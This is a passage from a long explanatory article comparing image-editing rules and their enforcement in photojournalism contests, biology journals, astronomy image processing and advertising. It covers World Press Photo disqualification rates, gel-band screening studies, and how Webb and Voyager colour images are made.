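| 2017 | 169 | 14 | 16 | 18% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 | 15% |
| 2024 | 141 | 9 | 29 | 27% |

The 2016 row may be slightly too low. The report lists 22 exclusions for obscured or eliminated content and then four for changes of hue, but doesn't make clear whether the four are among the 22. TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest* (2016) gave a total of 16 percent, which fits 29 exclusions better than 33.

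Two other contests don't fit the table because the foundation counted different things. World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2020 Photo Contest* (2020) counts photographers. The foundation requested the files of 341 entries and found that 27 photographers had broken the content rule and 6 the rule on tone. World Press Photo's *2023 Impact Report* counts photographs. Analysts reviewed 1,894 that year, and the contest excluded 196, or about 10 percent.

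The failure rate per photograph will usually be lower than the rate per entry, because a story contains several pictures and one failed picture can disqualify the whole story. If each photograph independently had a 3 percent chance of failing, a ten-photograph story would have a 26 percent chance of at least one failure. The maximum length of a story also changed, from ten pictures to eight in 2016 and back to ten in 2017, which would have changed the failure rate for stories even if photographers had behaved as before.

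The jump from 8 to 20 percent between 2014 and 2015 is also hard to interpret. PhotoShelter, a photographers' services company, pointed out that the contest had checked entries in different rounds in those two years, so nobody could tell whether manipulation had increased. The way entries were selected for checking kept changing. In 2018 the foundation asked for files earlier in the judging than before. In 2024 it requested files for 380 entries that regional juries had sent to the global jury, but its analysts reviewed only 141. The 38 entries excluded that year were 27 percent of those reviewed and 10 percent of those whose files it requested.

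The rule on tone changed as well. Up to 2018 it covered changes that hid the background, or people and objects in it. By 2020 it covered any loss of information in the picture that the jury considered significant. The foundation thought in 2016 that juries were becoming stricter about colour, and World Press Photo (2017) repeated this view. The next jury excluded only four entries for tone.

The separate rates for content and tone are more informative than the totals. Across the five contests in the table, between 4 and 13 percent of checked entries failed on content, a roughly threefold range, and between 2.5 and 21 percent failed on tone, a roughly eightfold range. Photographers' habits may have changed, but a new jury also decided each year, case by case, how much tonal change was too much, which would likely produce large swings in the tone rate. The content rate depends mostly on what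 photographers did and which entries the analysts examined.

These figures don't measure how common manipulation is among news photographers, or even among entrants. In 2024 the analysts reviewed fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 16,400 single pictures, stories and long-term projects in the contest, and juries had already selected those entries. Under the 2026 procedures, the first round selects for visual quality, and the comparison with camera files comes later. If removing clutter or deepening a sky helps a picture through the early rounds, altered pictures will be more common among finalists than among other entries. PhotoShelter asked in 2015 whether the jury had subconsciously favoured the manipulated images. The foundation's reports are not enough to test this, because they give no failure rate for entries eliminated early.

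### Did photographers know the standard?

After the 2015 disqualifications, the NPPA praised the contest's high standards but asked what kind of manipulation photographers had done, and whether they did it in their daily work or only for competitions. PhotoShelter complained that the industry had still not defined "excessive" processing.

The complaint was fair about tone. The contest's rule referred entrants to accepted industry standards, but Campbell had reported a few months earlier that the industry had no set limit on tonal changes, so photographers could not look up how far they were allowed to darken a sky. Photographers who cloned out objects had much less of an excuse. Every code that Campbell reviewed banned it, and he had posted examples on his website of changes that led to disqualification in 2014.

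The foundation spent 2015 consulting photographers and editors, then rewrote its rules for the 2016 contest and published videos of forbidden changes. The videos recreate the alterations from excluded photographs on other pictures, so photographers can see what went wrong without learning who did it.

Exclusions for cloning fell from 12 percent of checked entries in 2015 to 4 percent in 2016, as expected if the examples had helped. But the rate rose to 8 percent in 2017 and almost 13 percent in 2018, with the videos still available. Several photographers had made almost exactly the changes the videos showed as forbidden, usually removing something very small. Some who responded to the jury in 2016 apologised, and some said they had mistakenly sent files prepared for non-journalistic use. That is plausible for photographers who also work for commercial clients, for whom the same retouching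 would be normal.

Exclusions for changes in tone rose from 8 to 13 percent in the year the videos appeared. This may be partly because the jurors had watched them too. Entrants had a clearer warning from the examples, but the jury also had firmer grounds for excluding an entry. Some photographers admitted that they had lost detail by converting pictures to black and white badly.

The published examples largely address the complaint that nobody had explained the rules, but applying the rules still takes judgment. An entrant who compares a finished picture with a video may find that it falls somewhere between the acceptable version and the forbidden one, and can then only guess how the jury will vote.

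### Withdrawing a picture without the original

A contest can refuse entrants who don't send the camera file, but a news agency often can't demand the file from an outside source whose picture it distributes. In March 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children. The Associated Press, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Getty Images distributed it, then withdrew it within hours. The Associated Press pointed to an inconsistency around Princess Charlotte's left hand. The princess apologised the next day, saying that like many amateur photographers she occasionally experimented with editing.

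The palace didn't release an unedited version, so the agencies acted on flaws visible in the published image. Nobody outside the palace could establish how much had changed, or whether the edits had done more than combine the best expressions from several frames. The agencies didn't need to know, because their rules banned changes to content. A test based on whether the picture misled anyone would have been much harder to apply, since most viewers wanted to know whether the princess was well, and they couldn't judge that from a misaligned sleeve.

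The episode also exposed a weakness Campbell had described ten years earlier. Newspapers that buy pictures from agencies tend to leave ethical questions to the agencies, and organisations that commission photographers rely on the photographers' reputations. Among the organisations in his study, only Agence France-Presse used forensic software in-house. This trust works when a supplier has a job or contract to lose. The princess had neither, and the codes the agencies enforced had never applied to her. The agencies could withdraw the photograph only after newspapers and millions of people online had seen it.

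### Unaltered photographs that mislead

A photograph can mislead even when a pixel comparison with its camera file would find no changes. Campbell gives the example of Ami Vitale's pictures of women in Guinea-Bissau, which the BBC and people on social media used to illustrate a campaign for schoolgirls kidnapped in Nigeria. Propagandists have passed off Ron Haviv's 1992 photographs of the war in Bosnia as scenes from Ukraine.

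The best-known contest case came in 2015, alongside the mass disqualifications. Giovanni Troilo had won first prize for *The Dark Heart of Europe*, a bleak series about the Belgian city of Charleroi. The city's mayor objected to the portrayal, and critics asked whether Troilo had staged some of the scenes. One picture showed his cousin having sex in a car, which Troilo had lit with a flash placed inside. World Press Photo at first let the prize stand, but revoked it days later after learning that Troilo had taken another photograph in the series in Molenbeek, a district of Brussels, rather than in Charleroi.

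The decisive fault was therefore a false location in a caption. This was easy to disprove once someone knew where to look, while the argument about staging depended on what Troilo had asked his cousin to do and what viewers would assume. A photographer always affects a scene somewhat, if only by being there.

World Press Photo's *Code of ethics* now handles staging mainly through disclosure. Photographers must not recreate or stage events to mislead. They may photograph a re-enactment if it serves a clear purpose for the story, and they may pose a portrait, but the caption must mention any direct influence on the scene. After the jury chooses the winners, an outside research team checks whether the event took place, the place and date are right, and the caption names the correct people or animal species.

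Evidence about staging is much harder to obtain than a camera file. In February 2017 another photographer, Ramin Talaie, accused Hossein Fatemi of staging pictures in *An Iranian Journey*, which had won second prize for long-term projects. Talaie later published an article questioning 23 photographs, but World Press Photo considered only the six in the prize-winning story to be within its jurisdiction. It commissioned an independent investigator, Santiago Lyon, who spent hours interviewing five people with direct knowledge of how Fatemi had made the photographs and also spoke at length with Fatemi and Talaie. The foundation wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and it let the award stand.

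## Scientific figures: editing rules and screening before publication

In many biology papers, an image is the main evidence for the finding, so an edit that would hardly matter in a news photograph can change the apparent result of an experiment. In the early 2000s, the *Journal of Cell Biology*, published by Rockefeller University Press, drew up detailed editing rules and then checked every accepted paper against them, which no other journal did at the time. Its records and those of later screeners show that scientists often break such rules, usually without changing a conclusion, and that faulty figures are much harder to correct after publication.

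### What a gel band shows

Researchers use gels to find out which proteins a sample contains. They load the sample at one end of a slab of gel and run an electric current through it, which pulls small molecules along faster than large ones. Molecules of the same size end up together in a stripe called a *band*, and each sample runs in its own *lane*. To pick out one protein, researchers often make a *Western blot*. They transfer the proteins from the gel to a membrane and add antibodies that stick to that protein. A darker band generally means more of the protein. Many blots include a *loading control*, a protein that should be equally plentiful in every sample, to check that each lane received the same amount of material.

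Suppose a drug is meant to stop cells from making a certain protein. On the gel, the untreated cells show a dark band and the treated cells show a very faint one. Someone who mistakes the faint band for a smudge and erases it changes very few pixels, as with the trash can by the lake, but changes the finding from "the drug greatly reduces this protein" to "the drug eliminates it". If the protein helps a tumour grow, the remaining trace could explain why some cells survive treatment. A faint band in an unexpected place can matter too, because the cells may be making a second form of the protein. The person who ran the gel may not realise this, but another scientist who sees the figure might.

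### The Journal of Cell Biology's rules

The journal's rules are stricter about changes to part of an image than changes to all of it, much as newsrooms separate content from tone, but the journal's rules on tone are more precise. The first rule in *Digital Images and Misconduct*, the Council of Science Editors' guide for journals, is that authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature within an image. This rules out erasing a band, copying one from another lane, darkening a single band, and cleaning up the background with a cloning tool. It also rules out blackening real but pale gold particles, which microscopists use as markers. An author who wants readers to notice a particle can add an arrow.

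Authors may adjust the brightness or contrast of a whole image as long as nothing disappears. The condition is necessary because even a uniform adjustment can delete a band. Let brightness run from 0 for black to 255 for white, and let $v$ be a pixel's original value. The last column of this table compares how far the two bands stand out from the background.

| Adjustment | Background | Faint band | Dark band | Faint band's contrast as a share of the dark band's |
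| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 185 | 60 | 11% |
| Linear, $1.5(v - 50)$ | 225 | 202.5 | 15 | 11% |
| Stronger linear, $2(v - 50)$ | 255 | 255 | 20 | 0% |
| Nonlinear, $255(v/255)^2$ | 157 | 134 | 14 | 16% |

The first linear adjustment makes the faint band easier to see and keeps the proportion between the bands. The stronger adjustment pushes both the background and the faint band past the top of the scale, where the software records them as the same pure white. A pure white background is therefore a warning sign. *Restrictions on Image Manipulation* (2019), from Japan's medical research agency AMED, advises authors to leave a little background colour in a gel image.

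The nonlinear adjustment, a change of *gamma*, keeps both bands but makes the faint one look relatively stronger. Authors may use it if they disclose it in the figure legend. They may also assign artificial colours if they say so, as astronomers do with telescope images. Authors need to apply the same adjustments to all images that readers will compare, since darkening only the control would exaggerate its difference from the experiment.

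The journal developed some of these limits gradually. In *Figure manipulation*, its managing editor, Mike Rossner (2002), accepted lanes placed side by side even if they hadn't been neighbours on the gel, and didn't ask authors to mark the join. The rules he published the next year in *The JCB 2003* (Rossner, 2003) required authors to make such groupings explicit, but still allowed any brightness adjustment that applied to the whole image. By 2004 they also prohibited adjustments that hid or eliminated information.

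Under the 2004 guidance, authors can cut a lane out of a gel image and close the gap if a thin line marks the join. To compare amounts of protein across samples, they should run all the samples on one gel, since marking the joins between different gels isn't enough. Cells from several microscope views also need dividing lines if they appear in one picture, since readers would otherwise assume the cells were in the same view.

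An image may not contain more pixels than the instrument recorded. Shrinking an image is acceptable because each new pixel is an average of recorded ones. The ban on enlarging images predates generative tools and also covers ordinary interpolation.

These rules mostly concern what happens to an image after someone has chosen it. A scientist can still mislead readers by presenting an unusual result as typical or by choosing convenient microscope settings. AMED gives the example of a micrograph in which only some cells produce a protein. Cropping it to show only cells without the protein counts as falsification, even though every remaining pixel is accurate.

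### Breaking the rules with a correct conclusion

A researcher might load the wrong sample into one lane, know from earlier experiments that the right sample contains the protein, and copy in the band from the lane beside it. The paper's conclusion may well be true, but the figure would show a result that the experiment didn't produce. The 2004 guidance treats this as misrepresentation, along with weakening one band to make a series look more regular, even if nobody would interpret the series differently.

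The rule is strict partly because readers use figures to answer questions that the authors never asked. A clean picture also suggests careful work, since researchers often have to repeat an experiment several times to get one. Retouching lets them give that impression without doing the repeats. More fundamentally, if authors may correct an image to match what they already believe, the image gives nobody else a reason to share that belief.

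### How screening began

The Journal of Cell Biology began accepting manuscripts electronically in December 2001. Rossner soon worried that reviewers were printing the files, because a printout can hide alterations that are visible on a screen. According to the journal's *History*, staff formatting an accepted paper in 2002 then found a Western blot in which someone had adjusted a single band. The authors' original data showed that the change affected the interpretation, so the editors revoked the paper's acceptance and began screening the images in all accepted papers.

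Production staff screened each image by eye, adjusting its brightness and contrast to reveal edges and repeated patterns. If something looked wrong, the editors asked for the original data. Young (2008), in *Journals Find Fakery in Many Images Submitted to Support Research*, put the extra work at about 30 minutes per paper.

Two statistics from this programme became well known. About 25 percent of accepted papers had at least one figure that the authors needed to remake, and about 1 percent lost their acceptance. Both statistics come from Rossner. *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006), a news report, repeats the 25 percent from his interview with *The New York Times*, and AMED attributes both statistics to his writing from the same year. In *How to Guard Against Image Fraud* (2006), Rossner also urged other journals to adopt the journal's screening process.

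The 25 percent figure is rough. The Biologist's *Focus on*, a 2018 article based partly on an interview with Rossner, gives it as "up to 25%". Young reported in 2008 that the journal had found 250 papers with questionable figures and rejected 25 of them. If those 25 were 1 percent of accepted papers, the 250 would be 10 percent. The counts may use different definitions of a problem, since minor breaches might not have made a paper "questionable".

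The 1 percent figure is better supported, because it also appears in the journal's own history, which says the numbers first became public at a conference in November 2004. The journal revokes acceptance when the alteration calls a conclusion into question or when authors can't produce the original data. The Biologist adds that four editors must agree about the conclusions and that they don't investigate intent. The figure therefore isn't a rate of fraud, although the journal's editor Ira Mellman used that word in 2006.

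The rate of serious cases stayed near 1 percent from 2002 to 2013, according to The Biologist. The journal had publicised its checks widely by then, so the prospect of screening doesn't seem to have deterred many people from submitting such papers.

Other journals were quicker to copy the rules than the screening. *Hwang case review committee misses the mark*, a 2007 editorial in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, complained that most of them didn't screen routinely and so gave readers a false impression of what they enforced. Its example was a fraudulent stem cell paper in *Science*. One row of the paper's pictures supposedly showed four different cell lines, but a simple tonal adjustment revealed that two of the pictures were identical. The editors of *Science* maintained that screening wouldn't have caught the fraud. The editorial conceded that *Science* might still have published the paper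 if the authors had blamed a clerical error, but argued that screening would at least have led its editors to ask questions.

### Duplicated images in published papers

Screening records from one journal can't show how common faulty figures are elsewhere. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang examined 20,621 papers containing the term "Western blot", published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. Elisabeth Bik checked them all by eye. Her two co-authors independently reviewed the suspicious ones, and a paper counted as having inappropriate duplication only if all three agreed.

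They looked for inappropriate duplication, which means using the same picture, or part of it, as evidence for different experiments. They found it in 782 papers, or 3.8 percent:

| Type of duplication | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| The same picture appears twice unchanged | 230 |
| The second copy is shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 |
| Someone has altered the image, for example by copying bands or cells within it | 196 |

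Bik and colleagues consider the unchanged copies the most likely to be honest mistakes, because the other two types take some deliberate effort. They didn't count unmarked splices or cleaned-up backgrounds, neither of which the *Journal of Cell Biology* would accept. This is one reason 3.8 percent is so much lower than that journal's 25 percent.

The share of papers with duplications ranged from 0.3 percent in the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4 percent in the *International Journal of Oncology*. Bik and colleagues suggest that screening explains the lower rate. That is plausible, since the *Journal of Cell Biology* had certainly stopped some altered figures from being published, but the difference between journals isn't good evidence of how much screening achieved.

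The study didn't count how many figures each paper contained, and a paper with more blots has more chances to fail, as a longer photo story does. Authors may also take more care over papers for prestigious journals. Bik and colleagues found somewhat fewer duplications in journals with a higher impact factor, which measures how often a journal's articles are cited. The samples were also small. Apart from *PLoS One*, which supplied 8,138 papers, the journals contributed an average of 320 each, so a rate of 0.3 percent amounts to about one paper.

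Screening can also move bad figures from one journal to another. Rossner told Young about a paper that appeared in another journal with the same problems after the *Journal of Cell Biology* revoked its acceptance. Such a case widens the gap between the two journals in how many faulty figures they publish, but doesn't keep those figures out of the literature. If some authors avoid strict journals altogether, the gap widens further.

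Comparing the journal's own papers from before and after 2002 would be a better test, though still an imperfect one. Across all 40 journals, duplication was below 2 percent a year up to 2002 and jumped to 3.6 percent in 2003, so something besides one journal's policy was changing. Bik and colleagues mention that editing software became easier to get, and that the low resolution of older figures may have hidden earlier duplications.

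In *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, Bucci (2018) searched mainly with software and found a higher rate, flagging 78 of 1,364 randomly chosen papers (5.7 percent). Of the 299 papers with gel images, 65 (about 22 percent) had a suspicious one. Bucci also counted pictures reused from earlier papers, which Bik's team had not looked for. He found no link between a journal's impact factor and its rate of manipulation, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing differences between journals to their standards.

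### Software screening at fifteen microbiology journals

Early screening software was poor. In a 2008 test, one commercial program detected manipulation in only 10 of 22 images in which people had already found it. By the 2020s, programs had become useful for one task, finding copies.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) tried such a program, Imagetwin, for a year from March 2023. The program compares the images in a manuscript with each other and with a large database of published ones. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff checked its results. An image specialist looked at each match and subtracted one picture from the other in Photoshop, as World Press Photo's analysts do with camera files. Staff checked separately for splices and uneven enhancement, using older tools.

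Screening of 2,627 accepted manuscripts raised concerns about 410, or about 16 percent. These were duplication in 248 manuscripts, unmarked splices in 125 and enhancement of only part of an image in 37. Most authors hadn't known about the problem and could fix it by correcting the figure or explaining it in the text. Only 12 cases needed a discussion among editors. In three of these the authors had to repeat experiments, in three they could use data from existing replicates, and in six the journals revoked acceptance.

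Chaturvedi and colleagues found duplication in 248 manuscripts, which is 9.4 percent of the 2,627 that staff screened. They report a rate of 3.9 percent because they divided by 6,416, apparently all the manuscripts accepted during the year, many of which presumably had no suitable images. Since 3.9 percent is close to the 3.8 percent found in the 2016 study, they conclude that duplication has not increased in their data. But the 2016 study included only papers that mentioned Western blots, so 9.4 percent is the better rate to compare with it.

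Even that doesn't show that duplication has become more common. Software can catch copies that a person would miss, and about 5 percent of the duplications came from earlier papers, which the 2016 study didn't search. The pilot also counted control images that authors had reused without saying so, whereas Bik and colleagues had accepted reused controls if they came from the same experiment.

The pilot gives better evidence about the effect of delay on staff time. Resolving a problem took staff an average of 1.5 hours before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it sets an average against a maximum. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication*, an earlier study at one of the society's journals, found an average of 6 hours per published paper, still four times as long.

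These times don't include checking papers that turn out to be fine. Screening 100 papers by eye at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours. If nine of them had duplications, resolving those before publication would take another 13.5 hours, while correcting all nine after publication would take about 54. Screening by eye might take more staff time than it saved, so the savings depend on software that does the first pass quickly. Accuracy is a much stronger reason to screen, because readers won't notice every faulty figure after publication.

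Imagetwin could find problems only in photographic images such as blots and micrographs, not in graphs or drawings. More importantly, a program that looks for copies can't find a band that someone has erased, unless the patch over it repeats part of the background. It also can't match two photographs of the same tissue if they don't overlap. Editors need the original data to discover such changes, but most of the journals described here ask for it only when something already looks wrong. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, however, has required uncropped, unedited blots from all authors since 2012.

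### Error, beautification and fraud

A duplicated panel looks the same whether someone pasted the wrong file or never ran the control, but the figure's history before submission can make one explanation more likely. At the microbiology journals, the most common causes were placeholder images that authors forgot to replace and control images that they deliberately reused without disclosure, while mislabelled folders caused other cases. These are errors of record-keeping or disclosure, and the authors had nothing to gain from most of them.

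Beautification is deliberate, but the author usually believes the result and wants it to look cleaner. Linda Miller, then an executive editor at *Nature*, told Young that this was the motive in most cases of tampering. She advised authors to leave the blemishes in: "We like dirt—not all gels run perfectly." The 37 uneven enhancements in the microbiology pilot may include many such cases, although the journals' records don't establish motives.

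Fraud means the author intends to mislead readers about what the experiment found. It can be hard to distinguish from beautification, even when the alteration is large. In 2005 a spot check at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* found that a researcher had pasted the same bands into a figure repeatedly, flipping some of them. The US Office of Research Integrity concluded that she had improperly manipulated images there and in papers for three other journals, two of which retracted the papers. She told Young that she hadn't meant to deceive anyone and had been "trying to present it even better".

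The same journal later sorted its cases by seriousness. Williams, Casadevall and Jackson (2019), in *Figure errors, sloppy science, and fraud*, report on 200 papers that were close to acceptance. Editors found image problems in 55 of them:

| Seriousness | Papers | Typical problem | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 49 | A panel pasted twice by mistake, or reused without disclosure | Authors corrected or explained the figure |
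| Moderate | 4 | Different crops of one image representing different treatments | Editors reviewed the explanation and accepted correct original data |
| Major | 2 | Repeated reuse of this kind, or signs of alteration and possible fabrication | Editors rejected the paper |

The shares, 27.5 percent with any image problem and 1 percent rejected, are very close to Rossner's. The agreement is partly luck, because the two journals counted different things and two rejections are too few for a reliable rate. The microbiology journals revoked acceptance of only 0.23 percent of the manuscripts they screened. All three programmes still found many more figures that authors could fix than papers that had to be rejected.

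Williams and colleagues say that peer reviewers had missed the vast majority of the problems. Their own screening wasn't perfect either, and the journal has had to correct two papers that had passed it.

These journals can apply the rules without deciding what an author intended. They first establish what changed in the image, which determines whether the author broke a rule. Then they judge whether the conclusion still holds and whether the original data support it, which largely determines the penalty. An author who erased an irrelevant smudge has to remake the figure, while an author who can't produce the original may have the paper rejected even if the mistake was innocent. Intent matters mainly when a journal reports a case to the author's university or a government agency.

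### Correcting papers after publication

Before publication, a journal can hold a paper until the authors answer its questions. After publication, correcting a paper depends on someone noticing the problem, the authors finding old files, and editors being willing to act. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, show how badly this can fail. They had planned to review treatments for brain injury after subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, but no treatment had worked in patients, so they began to doubt the papers and checked their images instead.

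Of 608 papers, 243 (40 percent) were problematic, and 239 of those had faulty images. In 133 papers, an image overlapped with one in a different paper. The researchers used Imagetwin for most of the search, but they found some duplications it didn't detect. They investigated this field because its results looked implausible, so the 40 percent shouldn't be taken as typical of biology.

By the end of July 2025, publishers had responded to the 243 papers as follows:

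| Response | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | 55 | 22.6% |
| Retraction | 19 | 7.8% |
| Expression of concern | 7 | 2.9% |
| Notice of an investigation | 5 | 2.1% |

That leaves about 65 percent without a public response. Nine of the 55 corrected papers still had image problems, either because the correction did not fix all of them or because the researchers found new ones afterwards. In another case, the publisher at first replaced an image without telling readers.

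Some publishers had little time to respond, because the researchers were posting findings until the day of the final count. But most of the software search had ended by October 2024, and some of the papers had been in print for over a decade. Before this investigation, nobody had publicly flagged 231 of the 243.

A journal that does this work itself can act on a much larger share of papers. At *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, one of the microbiology society's journals, editors acted on 46 of 59 papers with duplications (78 percent), resulting in 41 corrections and 5 retractions. The two sets of papers differ in many ways, but the results suggest that low correction rates aren't inevitable.

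Uncorrected papers continue to affect later research. Aquarius and colleagues abandoned their planned review of treatments because they no longer trusted the evidence. They also found that an existing review of the subject cited ten of the problematic papers.

### Figures made with AI

Generated blots pose a new problem for screening because they needn't copy any existing image, so a duplication program may find no match. In 2025, Chaturvedi and colleagues considered detectors for AI-made or AI-altered images too unreliable.

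Rockefeller University Press's *Editorial Policies* allow contributors to the *Journal of Cell Biology* to use AI to generate content. The methods section must identify the AI-generated content, name the tool and its version, and describe how it was used. Contributors remain responsible for accuracy, and their use of AI must not break the journal's rules on image manipulation.

Disclosure therefore doesn't excuse every use. An author could presumably publish an AI-drawn diagram of a cell if they described how they made it. But if they used a generative tool to sharpen a blot and it added a band, the figure would break the rule against introducing features even if they disclosed the tool. An editor who suspects this can request the original scan and revoke acceptance if the authors can't supply it, although someone prepared to generate a blot could try to generate the scan too.

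## Astronomy, advertising and property: enhancement with disclosure

Viewers expect astronomers, advertisers and estate agents to improve their pictures, and a newsroom's ban on altering content would rule out much of their ordinary work. The limits on them mostly concern what the audience knows. Some rules require publishers to say that an image has been altered, some require them to supply the unaltered version as well, and some forbid changes that would mislead people about something they care about.

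### How a Webb image is made

The James Webb Space Telescope mainly detects infrared light, which people can't see. It takes separate black-and-white exposures through filters that each let through a particular range of wavelengths. Specialists at the Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore combine these into the colour pictures that the public knows, a process described in NASA's *How Are Webb’s Full-Color Images Made?*

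A new exposure looks almost completely black. Each pixel can have one of more than 65,000 shades of grey, and most of the interesting detail is near the dark end, so the specialists first rescale the brightness, which they call *stretching*. Suppose a thin patch of gas has a value of 100, a denser patch 200 and a star 50,000. Spreading the full range evenly over the 256 levels of an ordinary screen would put the gas at levels 0 and 1, which both look black, and the star at 195. A logarithmic scale would put the three at 106, 122 and 249. The gas becomes visible and the order from dim to bright stays the same, but the star's value falls from 500 times that of the thin gas to just over twice. Biology journals accept nonlinear adjustments like this one only if the figure legend mentions them.

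The specialists also enlarge the longer-wavelength exposures, because those from the shorter-wavelength near-infrared filters are typically twice the size. The *Journal of Cell Biology* would not allow this enlargement in a figure.

Next they remove *artifacts*, marks that come from the equipment rather than the target. An algorithm removes faint stripes left by the detector's electronics. A very bright star can leave a trace on the detector that appears in later exposures as a tiny extra star, which the specialists delete. Charged particles called cosmic rays leave bright dots and short lines. The specialists identify these by comparing several images of the same target, then fill each spot with the average of the surrounding background.

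These edits remove things that are visible in the file, but they make the picture more faithful to the sky. World Press Photo's exception for sensor dust follows the same reasoning. Stars too bright for the detector to measure are a harder case. Their centres appear black, and the specialists cover them with nearby pixels that are almost pure white. White is a better guess than black, but astronomers can no longer see from the finished picture that there was no usable data there.

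The specialists then assign colours in order of wavelength, with blue for the shortest, green for longer ones and red for the longest. Extra filters get colours in between. For the near-infrared picture of the Pillars of Creation, columns of gas and dust in the Eagle Nebula, they combined six exposures:

| Filter | Approximate wavelength in microns | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F090W | 0.90 | Deep violet |
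| F187N | 1.87 | Cyan |
| F200W | 2.00 | Teal |
| F335M | 3.35 | Yellow |
| F444W | 4.44 | Deep orange |
| F470N | 4.70 | Red |

The first combined picture looks foggy. The specialists increase the contrast and balance the colours until the background is neutral, usually using the core of a star as the reference for white. NASA says the editing "becomes more subjective" from here, and the specialists spend most of their time on this stage. They adjust hues to make the features under study stand out, crop the picture and choose its orientation. The Cosmic Cliffs in the Carina Nebula, for example, would look "heavy" upside down, like a mountain range above the horizon. The scientists who led the observations review the picture before its release.

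### What the colours preserve

The European Space Agency's guide *Image Processing* calls the Webb telescope's picture of the Pillars of Creation a *representative colour* image because its colours stand for wavelengths that the eye can't see. The picture can still be faithful to the telescope's measurements if the same rule assigns colours across the whole frame. An orange region then gives off relatively more long-wavelength light than a blue one, and a boundary between two colours marks a real change in the light. If a specialist recoloured one dull cloud by hand, viewers could no longer rely on any of the colours.

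Natural colours would sometimes show less of an object's structure than assigned colours. Hydrogen and sulfur in a glowing gas cloud both give off reddish light, but from different parts of the cloud. Showing both in red would make the picture look monochromatic and hide the cloud's structure, according to an article in Eos, an earth and space science magazine. For a 2007 picture of the Carina Nebula, image makers coloured the light from sulfur reddish, from hydrogen greenish and from oxygen blue.

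The number of filters also affects how much information the colours keep. If three exposures supply the red, green and blue channels, anyone can recover the exposures by separating the channels, at least before later adjustments. In the Pillars picture, each pixel starts as six measurements and ends as three numbers, so different mixtures of light can produce the same colour. Astronomers can avoid this problem by analysing the original exposures. These are in a public archive, although the research team often has exclusive use of them first, typically for a year.

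The colour rule can also change between pictures. Webb has a second camera for longer, mid-infrared wavelengths. In a picture of Stephan's Quintet, a group of galaxies, all the light from that camera appears in orange and red. In a combined picture of the Pillars, the specialists interleaved the colours of the two cameras, so a blue patch could represent light from either. NASA says this made the picture more compelling. But a viewer who assumes that blue always means the shortest wavelengths will misread it, so each picture needs its own key.

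The Carina picture could also mislead, because viewers can't tell by looking that its colours are less precise than its edges. The fine detail comes from the Hubble Space Telescope, which had observed the nebula at only one wavelength, while the colours come from a ground-based telescope with lower resolution.

According to ESA/Webb, the choice of colours is a matter of "aesthetic preference" as long as they follow the order of wavelengths. Many palettes follow that order equally well, so the specialists can pick the most attractive one without making the picture less accurate. Dropping a filter because it muddies the picture does lose information, and they consult the researchers first. Zolt Levay, who spent more than two decades making Hubble's public pictures, told Eos that they "are not scientific images" but should still be "scientifically valid".

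### How Neptune became too blue

Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft to have flown past Uranus, in January 1986, and Neptune, in August 1989. In the pictures released soon afterwards, Uranus is pale green and Neptune deep blue, and people have generally thought of them that way since. *Modelling the seasonal cycle of Uranus’s colour and magnitude* (Irwin, Dobinson and colleagues, 2024) showed that both planets are a similar greenish blue, with Neptune only slightly bluer.

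They began with Hubble observations that record a full spectrum at each point on a planet. From a spectrum, they could calculate the colour an average human eye would see, without guessing the brightness at wavelengths between filters. Voyager's camera had only a few filters, none of them red, so they used the Hubble spectra to fill the gaps in its data. They then processed Voyager's exposures of both planets in several ways to find out what had made Neptune look so blue.

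Part of the difference came from brightness. Neptune has a few very bright clouds, and scaling the picture to keep them from washing out leaves the rest of the planet dark. A larger part came from *gamma correction*, a standard adjustment that prepares brightness values for display on a screen. Without it, a screen exaggerates the differences between colours. For example, if a pixel should glow at 60 percent of full brightness in blue and 20 percent in red, the uncorrected ratio on the screen is nearly ten to one instead of three to one.

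Both are tonal choices that apply to the whole picture, and the higher contrast helped scientists see the Great Dark Spot and other faint features in Neptune's atmosphere. The captions disclosed the processing by describing the pictures as "enhanced" or "stretched", and planetary scientists knew that the colour wasn't accurate. But Irwin and colleagues say that the captions "inevitably got separated from the images" over the years. Heidi Hammel, an astronomer who wasn't involved in the study, said in the University of Oxford's *New images reveal what Neptune and Uranus really look like* (2024) that the mistaken idea of Neptune's colour had "bedevilled us for decades".

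Irwin and colleagues didn't trace how the captions disappeared or survey what people believed, so their explanation is informed opinion. It is still very plausible because anyone can copy a picture without the text underneath. A notice stored in the image file might last longer than a printed caption.

Even readers who saw the caption may not have understood from the word "enhanced" that Neptune is really greenish. The Uranus picture was close to true colour, so people who looked at the two planets side by side were comparing it with an enhanced image. Biology journals try to prevent this by requiring the same adjustments to all images that readers will compare.

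A "true colour" image also depends on a choice about brightness. When Irwin and colleagues gave Uranus and Neptune the same maximum brightness, the planets looked much alike. When they showed the planets at their relative size and brightness as seen from Earth, Neptune looked somewhat bluer.

### Retouched models and misleading claims

Retouched advertisements raise two separate concerns. They may show viewers bodies that nobody has and make them unhappy with their own, and they may exaggerate what a product does. Three countries have passed label laws that mainly address the first concern:

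| Country | In force since | Retouching that requires a notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | January 2013 | Making a model look thinner |
| France | October 2017 | Making a model's figure look slimmer or fuller |
| Norway | July 2022 | Changing the shape or size of a person's body, or their skin |

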